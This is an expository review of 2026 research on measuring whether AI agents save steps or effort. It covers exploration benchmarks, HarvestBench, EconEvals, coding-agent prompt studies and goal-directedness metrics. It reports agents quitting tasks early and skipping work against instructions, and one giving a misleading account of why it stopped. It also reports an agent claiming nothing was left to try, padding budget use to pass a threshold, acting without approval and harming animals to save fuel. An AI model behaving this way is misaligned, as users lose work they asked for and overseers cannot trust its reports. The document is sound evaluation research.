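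Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how far agents explore when they have no task. They put each agent in a simulated environment for up to 100 steps and told it to gather as much useful information as possible. They had listed in advance the places, objects and other facts that a good explorer should discover, and they calculated the share that each agent found. The table below covers ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. "Task training" means reinforcement learning with a reward only for completing tasks.

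| Agent | Steps taken | Share discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4 | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 7.4 | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.8 | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 43.4 | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 97.5 | 33.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.8 | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.8 | 89.3% |

Once trained on tasks, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after about 7 steps and discovered half as much as before. It can't have inferred that anyone wanted it to save steps, because the prompt asked for the opposite. The same training raised its success rate on actual tasks from 24.9% to 68.4%, averaged over three environments, so an evaluator who saw only those tasks could easily take its short episodes as a sign of good judgement.

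Task training doesn't always make agents stop sooner. After training, Qwen3-4B took 35.5 steps in ALFWorld, up from 19.2, but discovered slightly less. Taking many steps also doesn't guarantee good exploration. Llama 3.1-8B and Claude Opus 4.5 both used nearly all their steps in ScienceWorld, but Opus discovered more than twice as much as Llama.

An agent that explores poorly can waste many steps in episodes it fails. In failed episodes on ordinary tasks, Ye and colleagues found that 63.4% of actions were repeats for an agent trained only on tasks, compared with 24.9% for one they had also trained to explore. An average taken only over successful episodes leaves out these steps.

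Agents can also settle on one option before they know enough to choose. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model pass arithmetic questions to one of two other agents. One answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, which the model could learn only by trying them. GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B each played 30 runs of 50 rounds and saw a running record of the results. In most runs, the model settled on one agent within the first few rounds and stayed with it, often the worse one.

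Suppose the model tries both agents once, repeats this until one succeeds and the other fails, and from then on uses only the agent that succeeded. In any pair of trials, the better agent succeeds alone with probability $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ and the worse one with probability $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.20$. The model will therefore settle on the worse agent 40% of the time.

Even so, choosing the worse agent for all 50 rounds loses only 5 correct answers on average. Some early guessing is unavoidable, because it would take nearly 400 trials of each agent to reliably tell success rates of 50% and 60% apart. But a standard algorithm that gives extra weight to less-tested options chose the better agent more consistently. In larger experiments, models told to balance exploration with exploitation often did worse than random choice, which suggests that they lacked the skill to explore and weren't simply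 saving effort.

Every run in that experiment lasted 50 rounds, so settling early did not shorten any of them. In a task where each alternative takes several steps to try, the same behaviour would lower the step count, and the agent would look decisive when its first guess was right.

To rule out poor exploration, an evaluator can check what the agent had seen before it committed to a plan. Dupty and colleagues' agent visited more distinct places than the agent they compared it with, although its episodes were about a third shorter. They also trained two agents that differed only in the penalty for repeated observations. In familiar settings, the agent with the penalty visited an average of 6.2 places per episode, compared with 4.7 for the other, and saw the object it needed in 87.5% of episodes, compared with 76.6%. Poor exploration can't explain shorter episodes in an agent that explores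 more. It is also a less likely explanation for a model like Claude Opus 4.5, which explored widely when asked to.

### Giving up

An agent that can end an episode by declaring the task finished can save steps by leaving work undone. One researcher who gives long tasks to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 has described them stopping early, skipping large parts of the work and giving weak reasons for it, even when told to continue until a certain condition was met. This happened most on large tasks that he had not divided into smaller ones, and sometimes after a period of little progress. His observations are informal, and he had no comparison group and did not count how often it happened. Another user has described the opposite problem with Opus 4.6, which went ahead with work he had not clearly approved.

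Length penalties in training are one possible cause. Another is that the models learned to finish before they ran out of context. A third is that even an agent with no reluctance to work may stop early by mistake, since a decision to carry on can be reversed at the next step, but a decision to stop usually ends the episode. If an agent has 50 occasions to stop and a 2% chance of wrongly stopping on each, it will reach the end only $0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$ of the time. The researcher doubts that this explains most of what he saw, because he hasn't seen the models make equally unreasonable mistakes by being too thorough.

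A controlled experiment from 2026 gives firmer evidence, though for a different and weaker model. The experimenters asked Qwen3-Coder-30B, a coding model that doesn't reason before it answers, to add a small file to a Python project and write a script that would block any change while the project contained type errors (mismatches between kinds of data). The model then had to get its own change past the script, and the prompt told it to fix any errors that came up. The project already contained 10, 51 or 258 type errors. The experimenters ran the model 100 times at each level, with a limit of 100 steps per run.

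| Errors in the project | Runs that quit | Quit without fixing anything | Median steps before quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 56 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 20 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 17 |

As the number of errors increased, the number of runs that quit rose only moderately, but the model stopped attempting the task instead of attempting it and failing. In one run with 258 errors, it wrote that the script had blocked its change, cited this as proof that the script worked, and stopped. The model did not detectably cheat more as the errors increased, although 100 runs per level may be too few to detect a moderate change. Someone who saw only the step counts would think the model had become more efficient as the job got bigger.

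The experimenters then added a paragraph about grading to the version with 258 errors. When the paragraph promised credit in proportion to the errors fixed, the model began a genuine repair in 41 of 100 runs. When the paragraph said that partial fixes would earn nothing, the model did so in one run. Without the paragraph, it had done so in two. The model finished none of the repairs and never received any credit.

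The paragraph promising partial credit may have worked as a cue, in the same way as a sentence about costs. It defined the score as the share of errors fixed, which pointed the model to the part of the task it had been neglecting. The model's behavior also looks like a response to incentives, since a full repair would have taken more than 100 steps and effort could raise the score only if each fix counted. But the model never estimated how much work the errors would take, and seems to have reacted to their number.

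Giving up is a poor explanation if the agent has met every requirement, including those its closing message doesn't mention, and if it takes more steps when there is more to do. It can't explain GPT-5 mini's short successes in the grid game, where an agent succeeds only by getting out. Giving up could still keep penalties down in the episodes the agent loses, because an agent that stops moving walks into fewer hazards.

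## Experiments that change the cost or the instruction

To support the claim that an agent responds to the size of a penalty, an evaluator has to vary the penalty, because an agent that walks around hazards with a 10-point penalty might avoid them whatever the penalty. The evaluator can also keep the penalties fixed and change the instructions, to see how much of the agent's tendency to avoid losing points comes from the wording of the prompt.

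### A model of one choice

Suppose an agent in a grid game can pay for a scan before it steps onto an unfamiliar square. A simple model of its choice is

$$P(\text{scan}) = \sigma\big(\beta(V - \lambda c)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the scan in points, and $V$ is the value the agent places on the information. The weight on cost is $\lambda$, which is 0 if the agent ignores the cost and 1 if it counts the cost in full. The parameter $\beta$ measures how consistently the agent chooses the option it values more. An agent with $\beta$ near zero scans about half the time whatever the cost, while one with a large $\beta$ almost always takes the option it values more.

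An evaluator can calculate how much a scan should be worth. Suppose hitting a hazard loses the agent 20 points, the next square has a 50% chance of containing one, and a detour takes 6 extra steps that lose a point each. Without a scan, the agent does best to take the detour and lose 6 points. With an accurate scan, it needs the detour only half the time and loses 3 points on average, so the scan is worth 3 points.

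Now suppose the agent scans 60% of the time when a scan costs 1 point and 40% of the time when it costs 5. In the model, the log-odds of scanning, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, equal $\beta(V - \lambda c)$. They fall from 0.405 to −0.405 as the cost rises by 4 points, so

$$\beta\lambda = \frac{0.405 + 0.405}{4} \approx 0.20.$$

With about 100 independent choices at each cost level, a fall of this size would be good evidence for the cost-response claim. It wouldn't show how much weight the agent gives to cost, because 0.20 is the product of $\beta$ and $\lambda$. The three agents in this table behave identically at both cost levels.

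| Consistency β | Weight on cost λ | Value of information V | Scans at cost 1 | Scans at cost 5 | Scans at cost 5 after V rises by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| 2.03 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 60% | 40% | 97% |

The agent in the top row gives the cost full weight but chooses erratically, while the agent in the bottom row chooses very consistently but gives the cost almost no weight.

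If the evaluator knew that the agent valued the information at exactly 3 points, the two percentages would be enough. The agent is indifferent at a cost of 3, so $V = 3\lambda$ and $\lambda$ would be 1. But the agent may misjudge the hazard or habitually look around, so the evaluator also has to change the value of the information by a known amount. Lengthening the way round from 6 extra steps to 10 makes the scan worth 5 points instead of 3, and the three agents then behave quite differently (last column). This assumes that the agent notices the whole change. If it registers only half, the evaluator's estimate of $\lambda$ will be twice the true value.

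### Putting a price on a detour

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) varied a cost in this way in a farm game. A language model directs two tractors that collect corn. When something blocks a tractor's route, the autopilot stops and the model chooses whether to drive over it, swerve round it or leave the pasture. Swerving usually costs 2 units of fuel. Driving over an animal costs nothing, and the briefing never mentions animals. A fresh copy of the model makes each decision, with no memory of earlier ones.

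The pasture also contains rocks as a control. Hitting one uses 10 units of fuel and dents the tractor, so it is plainly worth using 2 units to avoid it. None of the nine models hit more than 1% of the rocks they met, which is good evidence that they understood the options and how much fuel each would use. Yet the share of animals they drove over, out of those they met, ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini.

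Hay bales are a second control, since a tractor can flatten them without penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided about 99% of animals and 99% of bales, which looks like general caution about hitting things. Terra flattened 70% of the bales, so such caution can't explain why it spared the animals.

Brazilek and colleagues then raised the fuel penalty for swerving, stopping at 8 units because above 10, swerving would be penalized more than hitting a rock and the control would no longer work. Claude Sonnet 5 hit 17% of animals when the penalty was 1 unit and 38.7% when it was 8. In the choice model, these rates give $\beta\lambda$ of about 0.16 per unit of fuel. If the same relation held at higher penalties, Sonnet 5 would be equally likely to swerve or hit the animal at about 11 units.

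The experiment tested six models at four prices from 2 to 8 units. Four of the models drove over significantly more animals as the price rose. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, showed no clear response. GPT-5 mini drove over so few animals to begin with that the experiment could have missed a change of less than 5 percentage points.

The same agent can look very sensitive to price or barely sensitive, depending on whether an evaluator reports the percentage change in the share of animals it drove over or in the share it spared. A 1% rise in price increased the share of animals that Sonnet 5 drove over by about half a percent. Terra was more sensitive by this measure, with an estimated increase of more than 1%, but it started from only 3 animals driven over in 712 encounters. Even at the highest price, Terra spared about 95% of the animals, and the share it spared fell by only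 0.026% for each 1% rise in price.

The cost-response claim therefore holds for at least four of these models, but they were given the cost explicitly. The game displayed how much fuel a swerve would use at every decision, and the briefing included the instruction "time is fuel, so do not waste either". Fuel's effect is still surprising, because no tractor ever ran out. Each had enough to bring in the whole crop without hitting anything, and Terra, which swerved round nearly every animal, also collected the most corn. The models may have been following the instruction to save fuel without working out whether it was scarce. Fuel can't explain all of the harm, since about 22% of possible swerves would have used no extra fuel and some models still drove over animals in those cases.

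Such an experiment is harder to analyse because, as in grid games, an agent's early choices affect the choices it faces later. A spared animal stays in the pasture and can block the tractor again. Repeats made up 70% of Terra's encounters and none of GPT-4o mini's. Brazilek and colleagues therefore treated each shift, rather than each encounter, as one observation when they compared conditions. Counting only the first encounter with each animal changed no model's rate by more than 5.5 percentage points.

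### What the briefing contributed

The low rates of driving over animals depended on a hint in the standard briefing, which listed crops, teamwork and morality as the criteria for scoring the models' team but deliberately left morality undefined. When Brazilek and colleagues removed the morality criterion, the rate for Terra rose from 0.4% to 100%, and all six reasoning models with comparable results drove over at least 84% of the animals they met. Most of these models did infer something from the hint, since they had to work out that moral conduct included sparing a pig, but without it they mostly did what used the least fuel. Stating the goal also changed one model's behaviour in Boat Race, though it closed only about half of the gap to a stronger model.

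The researchers also made the objective explicit by listing the treatment of animals in the briefing as something they would score. The rate fell from 19.0% to 0.6% for Sonnet 5 and from 7.5% to 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models could therefore spare nearly every animal, so inability does not explain their higher rates under the standard briefing. Telling the models only that the shift was an evaluation lowered Sonnet 5's rate to 10.1% and had no clear effect on Haiku's.

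Text with no obvious connection to animals also affected the rate. The standard briefing contained four bullet points about driving, left over from an earlier version of the game. Deleting them cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 38.7% to about 4% and Sonnet 5's from 17.8% to about 3%. Neutral text of the same length did not bring the higher rate back, so the drop was not due to length. Restoring one bullet point at a time recovered only 2 to 5 of the 36 percentage points that Gemini's rate had lost, so no single bullet point explained the drop either.

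Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the bullet points led the models to answer as machine operators following rules. When the section was present, Gemini's written reasoning included more quotes from the rules and fewer mentions of morality, which fits this explanation. But the section also repeated that flattening things was free, so it may have made the price more prominent. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who changes a price has to keep the rest of the prompt identical, including parts that seem irrelevant.

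### Knowing the price and knowing the odds

An agent can take cost into account and still respond badly to it, because it can't tell whether information is worth the cost. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

In the simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can check a box or commit to one, and each check multiplies the value of the prize by a factor $\gamma$. If there are only two boxes and one has a 70% chance of holding the prize, committing to it at once is worth 0.7 on average. A single check reveals where the prize is, so checking first is worth $\gamma$. The agent should therefore check only if $\gamma$ is above 0.7.

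Given the discount but not the probabilities, Qwen3-8B followed the researchers' reference strategy in 23% of 100 problems. No agent could reliably follow that strategy without the probabilities, so this result doesn't show that the model ignored the discount. With the probabilities in the prompt, it followed the strategy in 94% of problems. With the same probabilities but its reasoning switched off, it did so in only 20%. The model could weigh the discount against the information it would gain, but it needed both the probabilities and its reasoning to do so.

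The 94% only approximately measures optimal play. Ding and colleagues state the strategy as committing when the most likely box has a probability above $\gamma$, and otherwise checking that box. This is optimal for two boxes but can be too cautious for three. If the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25% and $\gamma$ is 0.55, committing at once is worth 0.50, while checking the most likely box first is worth about 0.43.

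In a more realistic task, the model answered 1,000 factual questions and could look each one up once. A lookup multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. The model answered 22.6% of the questions correctly without lookups and 57.8% with them, so for a question of average difficulty, a lookup raises the expected reward only if the factor is above $0.226/0.578 \approx 0.39$.

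With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B looked up 97.7% of the questions, at almost any lookup penalty. With reasoning on, it looked up 61.4% and adjusted only weakly to the penalty. Ding and colleagues then gave the model estimates of how likely it was to be right with and without a lookup. The overall share of questions it looked up changed little, to 65.3%, but it looked up many more when the penalty was low and fewer when it was high, which the overall share doesn't show. Average reward rose only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293.

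Ding and colleagues also trained the model to save effort. Its task was to load a data file without knowing the format, such as which character separated the columns. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code and see what happened. Every test and every run reduced the reward, and they trained the model at four ratios between the two penalties.

Training cut the average number of tests per task from 2.67 to 2.13, but the trained agent never ran its code without testing first, even when a run cost less than a test. Only agents given estimated probabilities for each format sometimes ran the code first. An evaluator who saw the lower count might conclude that the trained agent understood the costs, when part of its behaviour was a fixed routine. This is direct evidence that training against costs can make an agent use fewer tests without making it respond properly when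 the costs change.

### Erratic choices and steady preferences

An experiment that changes the cost can also mislead if the agent's choices vary a lot between runs. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with litmus tests, in which a model has to choose between conflicting objectives. Each test produces a litmus score for the trade-off the model makes, a reliability score for how consistently it makes that trade-off, and a competency score for how well it does when given a single clear goal. The litmus and reliability scores correspond roughly to $\lambda$ and $\beta$ in the choice model.

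One test offers a user $100 now or a larger sum later, and asks the model to choose on the user's behalf. The researchers vary the larger sum and the delay, and look for the annual interest rate $r$ that best fits the model's choices. A perfectly consistent model with that rate would switch to the later payment once it exceeded $100e^{rT}$ dollars, where $T$ is the delay in years. For a given delay, the reliability score is

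$$1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\int_{\mathcal{X}} |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx$$

where $f(x)$ is the share of times the model chose a later payment of $x$, $g(x)$ is the choice of the perfectly consistent model (0 or 1), and $\mathcal{X}$ is the range of payments tested, with length $|\mathcal{X}|$. Choosing at random gives 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.98 with an implied rate of 4.9%, so it switched at about $105 for a delay of one year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 11.4% but a reliability of only 0.80, so its rate is a less precise description of what it did.

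Low reliability can also come from a consistent preference that is too complicated for the fitted model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's reliability score was 0.84 across all delays together but at least 0.89 for each delay separately, partly because it was more impatient about one-month delays. Fish and colleagues suggest that it may have taken into account the inconvenience of having to wait at all, regardless of how long.

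In another test, the model assigns tasks to four workers over 30 rounds. Its instructions are to maximise the company's revenue and minimise differences in pay, with no weighting between the two goals. A score of 0 means it equalised pay, and 1 means it maximised revenue. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 0.19, which suggests a preference for equality. But all 18 of its runs scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so a new run could end up close to either extreme. Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 0.69 with a reliability of 0.89, while the next-highest of the 16 models averaged 0.33. Gemini's competency score was 0.98, so it could equalise pay when told to. Noise or a lack of skill is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between Gemini and the other models.

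Fish and colleagues tested whether the interest rates of six models changed when the prompt included one of 36 names for the user. The names made almost no difference, and the choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation. This is reassuring, but adding a name changes the prompt much less than the leftover driving instructions in HarvestBench do. Fish and colleagues recommend using the scores mainly to rank models, without assuming that a particular value will carry over to other settings. The same caution applies to a weight on cost estimated in a grid game.

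### Changing the words of a coding task

In HarvestBench and *EconEvals*, the model had to decide what to value. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, studied instructions about how to work, which shouldn't affect what counts as success. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and collected 4,644 valid runs, in which six large open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 5 worked on 24 small coding tasks. Most of the main prompts added a sentence or two but kept the goal, the success criteria and the test command the same.

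| Added instruction | Reasoning, compared with no addition | Effect on the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best | 2.4 to 7.4 times | No more edits, few if any extra tool calls |
| Think very deeply and keep verifying the reasoning | 1.6 to 2.2 times | No clear change |
| Be absolutely certain and keep re-checking the result | 1.3 to 1.9 times | About two more tool calls after the tests had passed |
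| Work efficiently, make the smallest sufficient change and stop | 0.5 to 1.2 times | No clear change |

Repeating the task in other words left the amount of reasoning about the same, so the longer prompt did not cause the extra reasoning. The extra reasoning did not improve the success rate, which was 96.5% with the plain prompt and 95.2% when agents were told to compare several approaches. However, the tasks were so easy that the experiment could not have detected a difference of less than about 2.8 percentage points, and few required a choice between designs, where comparing approaches might be most useful.

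The instruction to compare approaches had the largest effect on reasoning, but the agents compared the alternatives in their reasoning and then implemented only one. An instruction to be certain changed the number of steps more, because agents re-ran tests that had already passed. In the most extreme case, Kimi-K2.6 ran a passing set of tests six more times. An evaluator who recorded only steps would have missed most of these effects.

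The instruction to work efficiently had little effect on five of the six open models, while GLM-5.2 did about half as much reasoning when given it. Even the plain prompt named the file to change and told the agent to stop when the tests passed, so there was little waste left to remove. A weak response to the instruction therefore doesn't show that an agent ignored it, because the agent may already have been working efficiently.

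The same instruction to be efficient may be harmful when the agent has to discover part of the task. On a task with an ambiguous description, agents given the instruction failed hidden tests in three of five runs, compared with none of five without it. Chance could produce a gap that large about one time in six. Still, the failures had a clear reason, since the agents had never opened the file that contained the missing requirements.

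Weinberger and Hozez also checked whether the results depended on exact phrasing. Every paraphrase of the instruction to compare approaches increased reasoning, but the increase ranged from 3.0 times for a concise version to 6.7 times for a wordy one. An evaluator can therefore be fairly confident about the direction of such an effect but much less confident about its size.

A model's baseline number of turns also depends on the software around it. On matched tasks, open models took two to seven times as many turns in Anthropic's Claude Code as in PI.DEV, a simpler program, with similar success rates.

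More effort can help. In a separate experiment on 25 hard software repairs, Weinberger and Hozez varied the effort setting that developers can choose for a model. Sonnet 5 solved 12 tasks at low effort and 19 at high effort, but 17 at the highest setting. Claude Opus 5 solved 17, 18 and 16 at the same three settings. An agent's default of using little effort may suit some tasks but not others.

### Getting an agent to use more of its budget

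An evaluator can easily mistake a largely unspent budget for evidence that an agent prefers to save, as a 2026 case study shows. Claude Opus 4.6 had to discover which qualities in poems a hidden judge rated highly. It wrote instructions for a poem-writing model and could use a fixed budget of labels to have the judge rate the results. With larger budgets, the agent used more labels in total but a smaller share of those available.

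The researchers changed how the agent worked without changing what a label was worth. In one condition, whenever the agent submitted its answer, a fresh copy took over with a summary from its predecessor and access to the earlier results. This change, combined with a prompt that described high scores as achievable and gave advice on how to search, roughly doubled the final score at every budget. Agents with the largest budget also worked much longer and used more labels. Frequently shortening the agent's history had a similar effect.

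This is good evidence that the agent's default effort was not a fixed preference about how much of a budget to use. It doesn't rule out a preference for using less within each attempt, because each fresh copy decides separately when to stop, and several copies that stop early can together use more than a single copy would. But the results with shortened histories suggest that the stopping point also depended on how much text the agent had accumulated.

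The agent's beliefs about the task had a separate effect on its scores. An agent that believes it has reached the best achievable score has no reason to continue, even if labels are free. The note on what was achievable, together with the advice, improved scores without increasing the number of labels used, and the agent reasoned more about each label. With the note alone, GPT-5.5's score at a budget of 1,000 labels rose from 0.13 to 0.41.

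Pushing the agent directly worked less well. When the researchers answered every submission by telling the agent to work harder, it eventually claimed in 13 of 15 runs that there was nothing left to try, and it stopped buying labels with more than half of the budget left on average. When the researchers refused to accept a final answer until the agent had used 95% of its labels, it used more of its budget, but it bought large batches of ratings for instructions it had already tested, and much of the extra purchases served only to reach the threshold.

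### A factorial test for the grid game

An evaluator could combine these methods to test the claim about the grid game. The design below is only a proposal. It is factorial, meaning it tries every combination of the conditions.

| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Score | Shown after every step, or hidden |
| Cost of a step | 0, 1 or 5 points |
| Instruction about effort | None, "Be efficient", or "Take as many steps as you need" |

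This makes 18 combinations. Each agent would play the same 50 maps with the same random events in every combination, or 900 episodes per agent. The prompt would say that a hazard costs 10 points but leave out the cost of a step and the sentence "Actions have costs". The agent could then learn the cost of a step only by watching the score.

Each map needs a trade-off between distance and safety, because if one route is both shortest and safest, an agent has no reason to change its route when the step penalty changes. Each map could begin with a corridor of five squares, so that the agent sees how several steps affect its score before it has to choose. The corridor would lead to a fork, where the straight route crosses a visible hazard and the detour takes four more steps. With a penalty of 0, 1 or 5 points per step, the detour loses an extra 0, 4 or 20 points but avoids losing 10 to the hazard.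 An agent whose objective is a high score should take the detour when the penalty is 0 or 1 and go straight when it is 5.

The main result would be which route the agent takes at the fork, recorded for every episode that reaches it, whether or not the agent later finds the exit. This avoids the selection effect of averaging only over successful episodes. The evaluator would still need to report how many episodes reach the fork in each condition.

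The explanations for economical behaviour make different predictions:

| Explanation | Step cost rises, score shown | Score shown instead of hidden | "Be efficient" | "Take as many steps as you need" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent inferred that the score matters | Switches from going round to going straight | Route begins to depend on step cost | May go straight more often, but still responds to cost | May go round more often, but still responds to cost |
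| It reacts to any hint of frugality | No change | Goes straight more often, even when steps are free | Goes straight more often | Goes round more often |
| It has a habit of brevity from training | No change | No change | Little change | Little change |
| It explores too little | No change | No change | Looks around even less | Takes more steps but sees few new squares |
| It gives up | Fewer exits | Fewer exits if the score is falling | Fewer exits | More exits |

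Several of these explanations may be true of the same agent, so the evaluator should estimate the size of each effect rather than choose one explanation. When the score is hidden, the agent cannot learn the cost of a step, so any apparent response to the cost must come from chance or a fault in the experiment. The evaluator can therefore use these episodes to check the experiment.

With the score shown, the three instructions together provide 150 episodes at each step cost, enough to detect a change of about 16 percentage points in the share of straight routes if the episodes are independent. Since each map appears in every condition, the analysis should compare results map by map. The design is much less able to detect whether an instruction changes the response to cost, because each combination has only 50 episodes. That response would have to differ by about 40 percentage points between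 two instructions to be detected as reliably. Using several paraphrases of each instruction would also be sensible, given how much the effect of wording varied in Weinberger and Hozez's experiments.

To estimate how much weight the agent gives to cost, the evaluator would also have to change the value of going round. A second set of maps could have hazards that deduct 30 points. Going round would then be worthwhile even at 5 points a step, because the detour would deduct only 20. An agent that weighs the two amounts should return to the longer route, while one that just hurries when its score falls quickly should still go straight through the hazard.

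If the agent doesn't respond to the step penalty at all, it may not care about the score, or it may not have noticed how fast the score was falling. The evaluator could repeat the test with the penalty per step stated in the prompt. If the agent responds only then, it can take the penalty into account but did not work it out from the score.

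## Separating what an agent is trying to do from what it can do

An agent that takes a long route may place no weight on the number of steps, or it may have missed a shorter route. A low step count is primarily evidence of skill, because any agent that heads competently for the exit will take few steps, whether or not it is trying to save them.

GPT-5 mini's behaviour in the grid game is ambiguous in this way. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka plotted how often each model used each kind of action as an episode went on. Early in an episode, GPT-5 mini spent many more of its steps than the other strong models on scanning and measuring, which reveal more of the map. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka interpret this as a strategy of looking first and moving efficiently afterwards, which may well be why its successful episodes were short. But looking first is also sensible for an agent that is only trying to get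 out, so the plot helps to explain how GPT-5 mini saved steps without showing whether it was trying to save them.

Long routes are just as ambiguous. Arghal and colleagues hid each part of a grid until the agent came within three squares of it. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps for no reason, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen, although it had a full record of its moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. These were informal first tests without published counts. An evaluator with only the step counts might have concluded that the models didn't mind long routes. Their written reasoning suggests a different cause, because they thought about the next move and almost never about where they had been.

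### Performance relative to capability

Everitt and colleagues tried to remove skill from the comparison. They define goal-directedness as an agent's willingness to use the capabilities it has towards a given goal, and measure it as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{capable}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here $R$ is the result on the task, such as the height of a tower, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The three averages are for the agent's actual behaviour, random choices, and the best that an agent with the same capabilities could do. A value of 1 means that the agent made full use of its capabilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

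The difficult part is estimating $R_{\text{capable}}$. In the simplest task, the agent has to stack the two tallest blocks, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%. The researchers first had each model only measure blocks and recorded the errors in its final estimates. They then simulated the tower task using errors drawn from that record. Suppose the true heights are 9.0, 8.6, 7.8 and 6.0 cm, and the simulated estimates are 8.8, 7.9, 8.3 and 6.1 cm. The simulated agent stacks the first and third blocks and gets a 16.8 cm tower, although 17.6 cm was possible. The average height over 10,000 such simulations is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully for the tower as it did when measuring was its only job.

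Suppose agents A and B each build towers from two of four blocks, and both average 16.4 cm. Block heights are spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm, so a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. Agent A can measure blocks well enough to average 16.9 cm, but Agent B can measure them only well enough to average 16.4 cm.

$$\text{GD}_A = \frac{16.4 - 15}{16.9 - 15} \approx 0.74 \qquad \text{GD}_B = \frac{16.4 - 15}{16.4 - 15} = 1$$

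Their towers are equally tall, but Agent B did all it could and Agent A did not.

Because the formula uses the tower's height, it doesn't penalise an agent for skipping measurements it doesn't need. In one run with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the two shorter-looking blocks once each and the two taller-looking ones four times each, and it built the tallest possible tower.

Three other tasks use more capabilities. In the first, the agent is given the blocks' heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The researchers estimated its capability from how many arrangements it could generate, how accurately it added up heights, and how well it picked the best arrangement from a list. In the second, it also has to build the towers, while 20% of its actions are replaced with random ones and Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines everything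 and also requires the agent to measure the blocks.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. None was fully goal-directed on the two tasks that required measuring, though the shortfalls of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough to be due to chance. Several models made full use of their capabilities when they only had to think of an arrangement. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so their goal-directedness was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the measure reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

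The researchers also tested whether long conversations caused the models' underperformance. They led the Gemini models through the measuring and building jobs one after another in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its measuring ability allowed.

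The main weakness is that a model may also be careless in the measuring job, which would make its estimated capability too low and its estimated goal-directedness too high. A model might also fail because it doesn't see how the smaller jobs fit together, and the formula would count this as unwillingness. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. They also excluded runs that did not finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100, so the results leave out some failures, mainly by the smaller models.

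### When the goal is low cost and nobody stated it

Suppose an evaluator uses the same formula to test whether an agent is trying to save steps, although its prompt only tells it to reach the exit. The result $R$ is now the negative of the number of steps. A random agent wanders until it reaches the 200-step limit. The agent under test averages 12 steps when told to find the shortest route and 15 with its ordinary prompt.

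$$\text{GD} = \frac{-15 + 200}{-12 + 200} \approx 0.98$$

An agent that needlessly took 30 steps would still get 0.90. Nearly all of each value comes from getting out, and the prompt did include that instruction.

A better baseline is the same agent when it has been told to take as many steps as it likes. Let $n$ be the agent's average with no instruction about steps, $n_{\text{free}}$ its average with that permission, and $n_{\text{few}}$ its average when told to take as few steps as possible. An evaluator could then calculate

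$$\frac{n_{\text{free}} - n}{n_{\text{free}} - n_{\text{few}}}$$

If the agent takes 18 steps with permission, the result is $(18-15)/(18-12) = 0.5$. Without being asked, it saves half of the steps it can save. The maps should be easy enough for the agent to get out every time, so that the averages cover the same episodes. If the agent takes 12 steps under every instruction, the fraction is undefined. Either the maps leave no room for extra steps or the agent ignores instructions about steps.

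The formula measures how far an agent's behaviour serves a goal that the evaluator has chosen. It does not show where the goal came from, so even a value near 1 would not show that the agent had inferred anything from the task. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their output short and finish promptly, and their measure covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that measures each block once may therefore have a low value for building tall towers and a high value for saving effort, based on the same behaviour.

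### Optimal paths and altered grids

In the main experiments by Arghal and colleagues, the prompt told the agent to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, so indifference is unlikely to explain long routes. The agent could also see the whole grid. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B ten times on each of 300 generated grids, from 7 to 15 squares across, and used a standard planning algorithm to check whether each move lay on a shortest path.

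On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves were correct, compared with 78.7% on the largest. The agent made no wrong moves in open grids, but a third of its moves were wrong in mazes with only one route between any two squares. The instruction to save steps was the same throughout, so these differences reflect ability.

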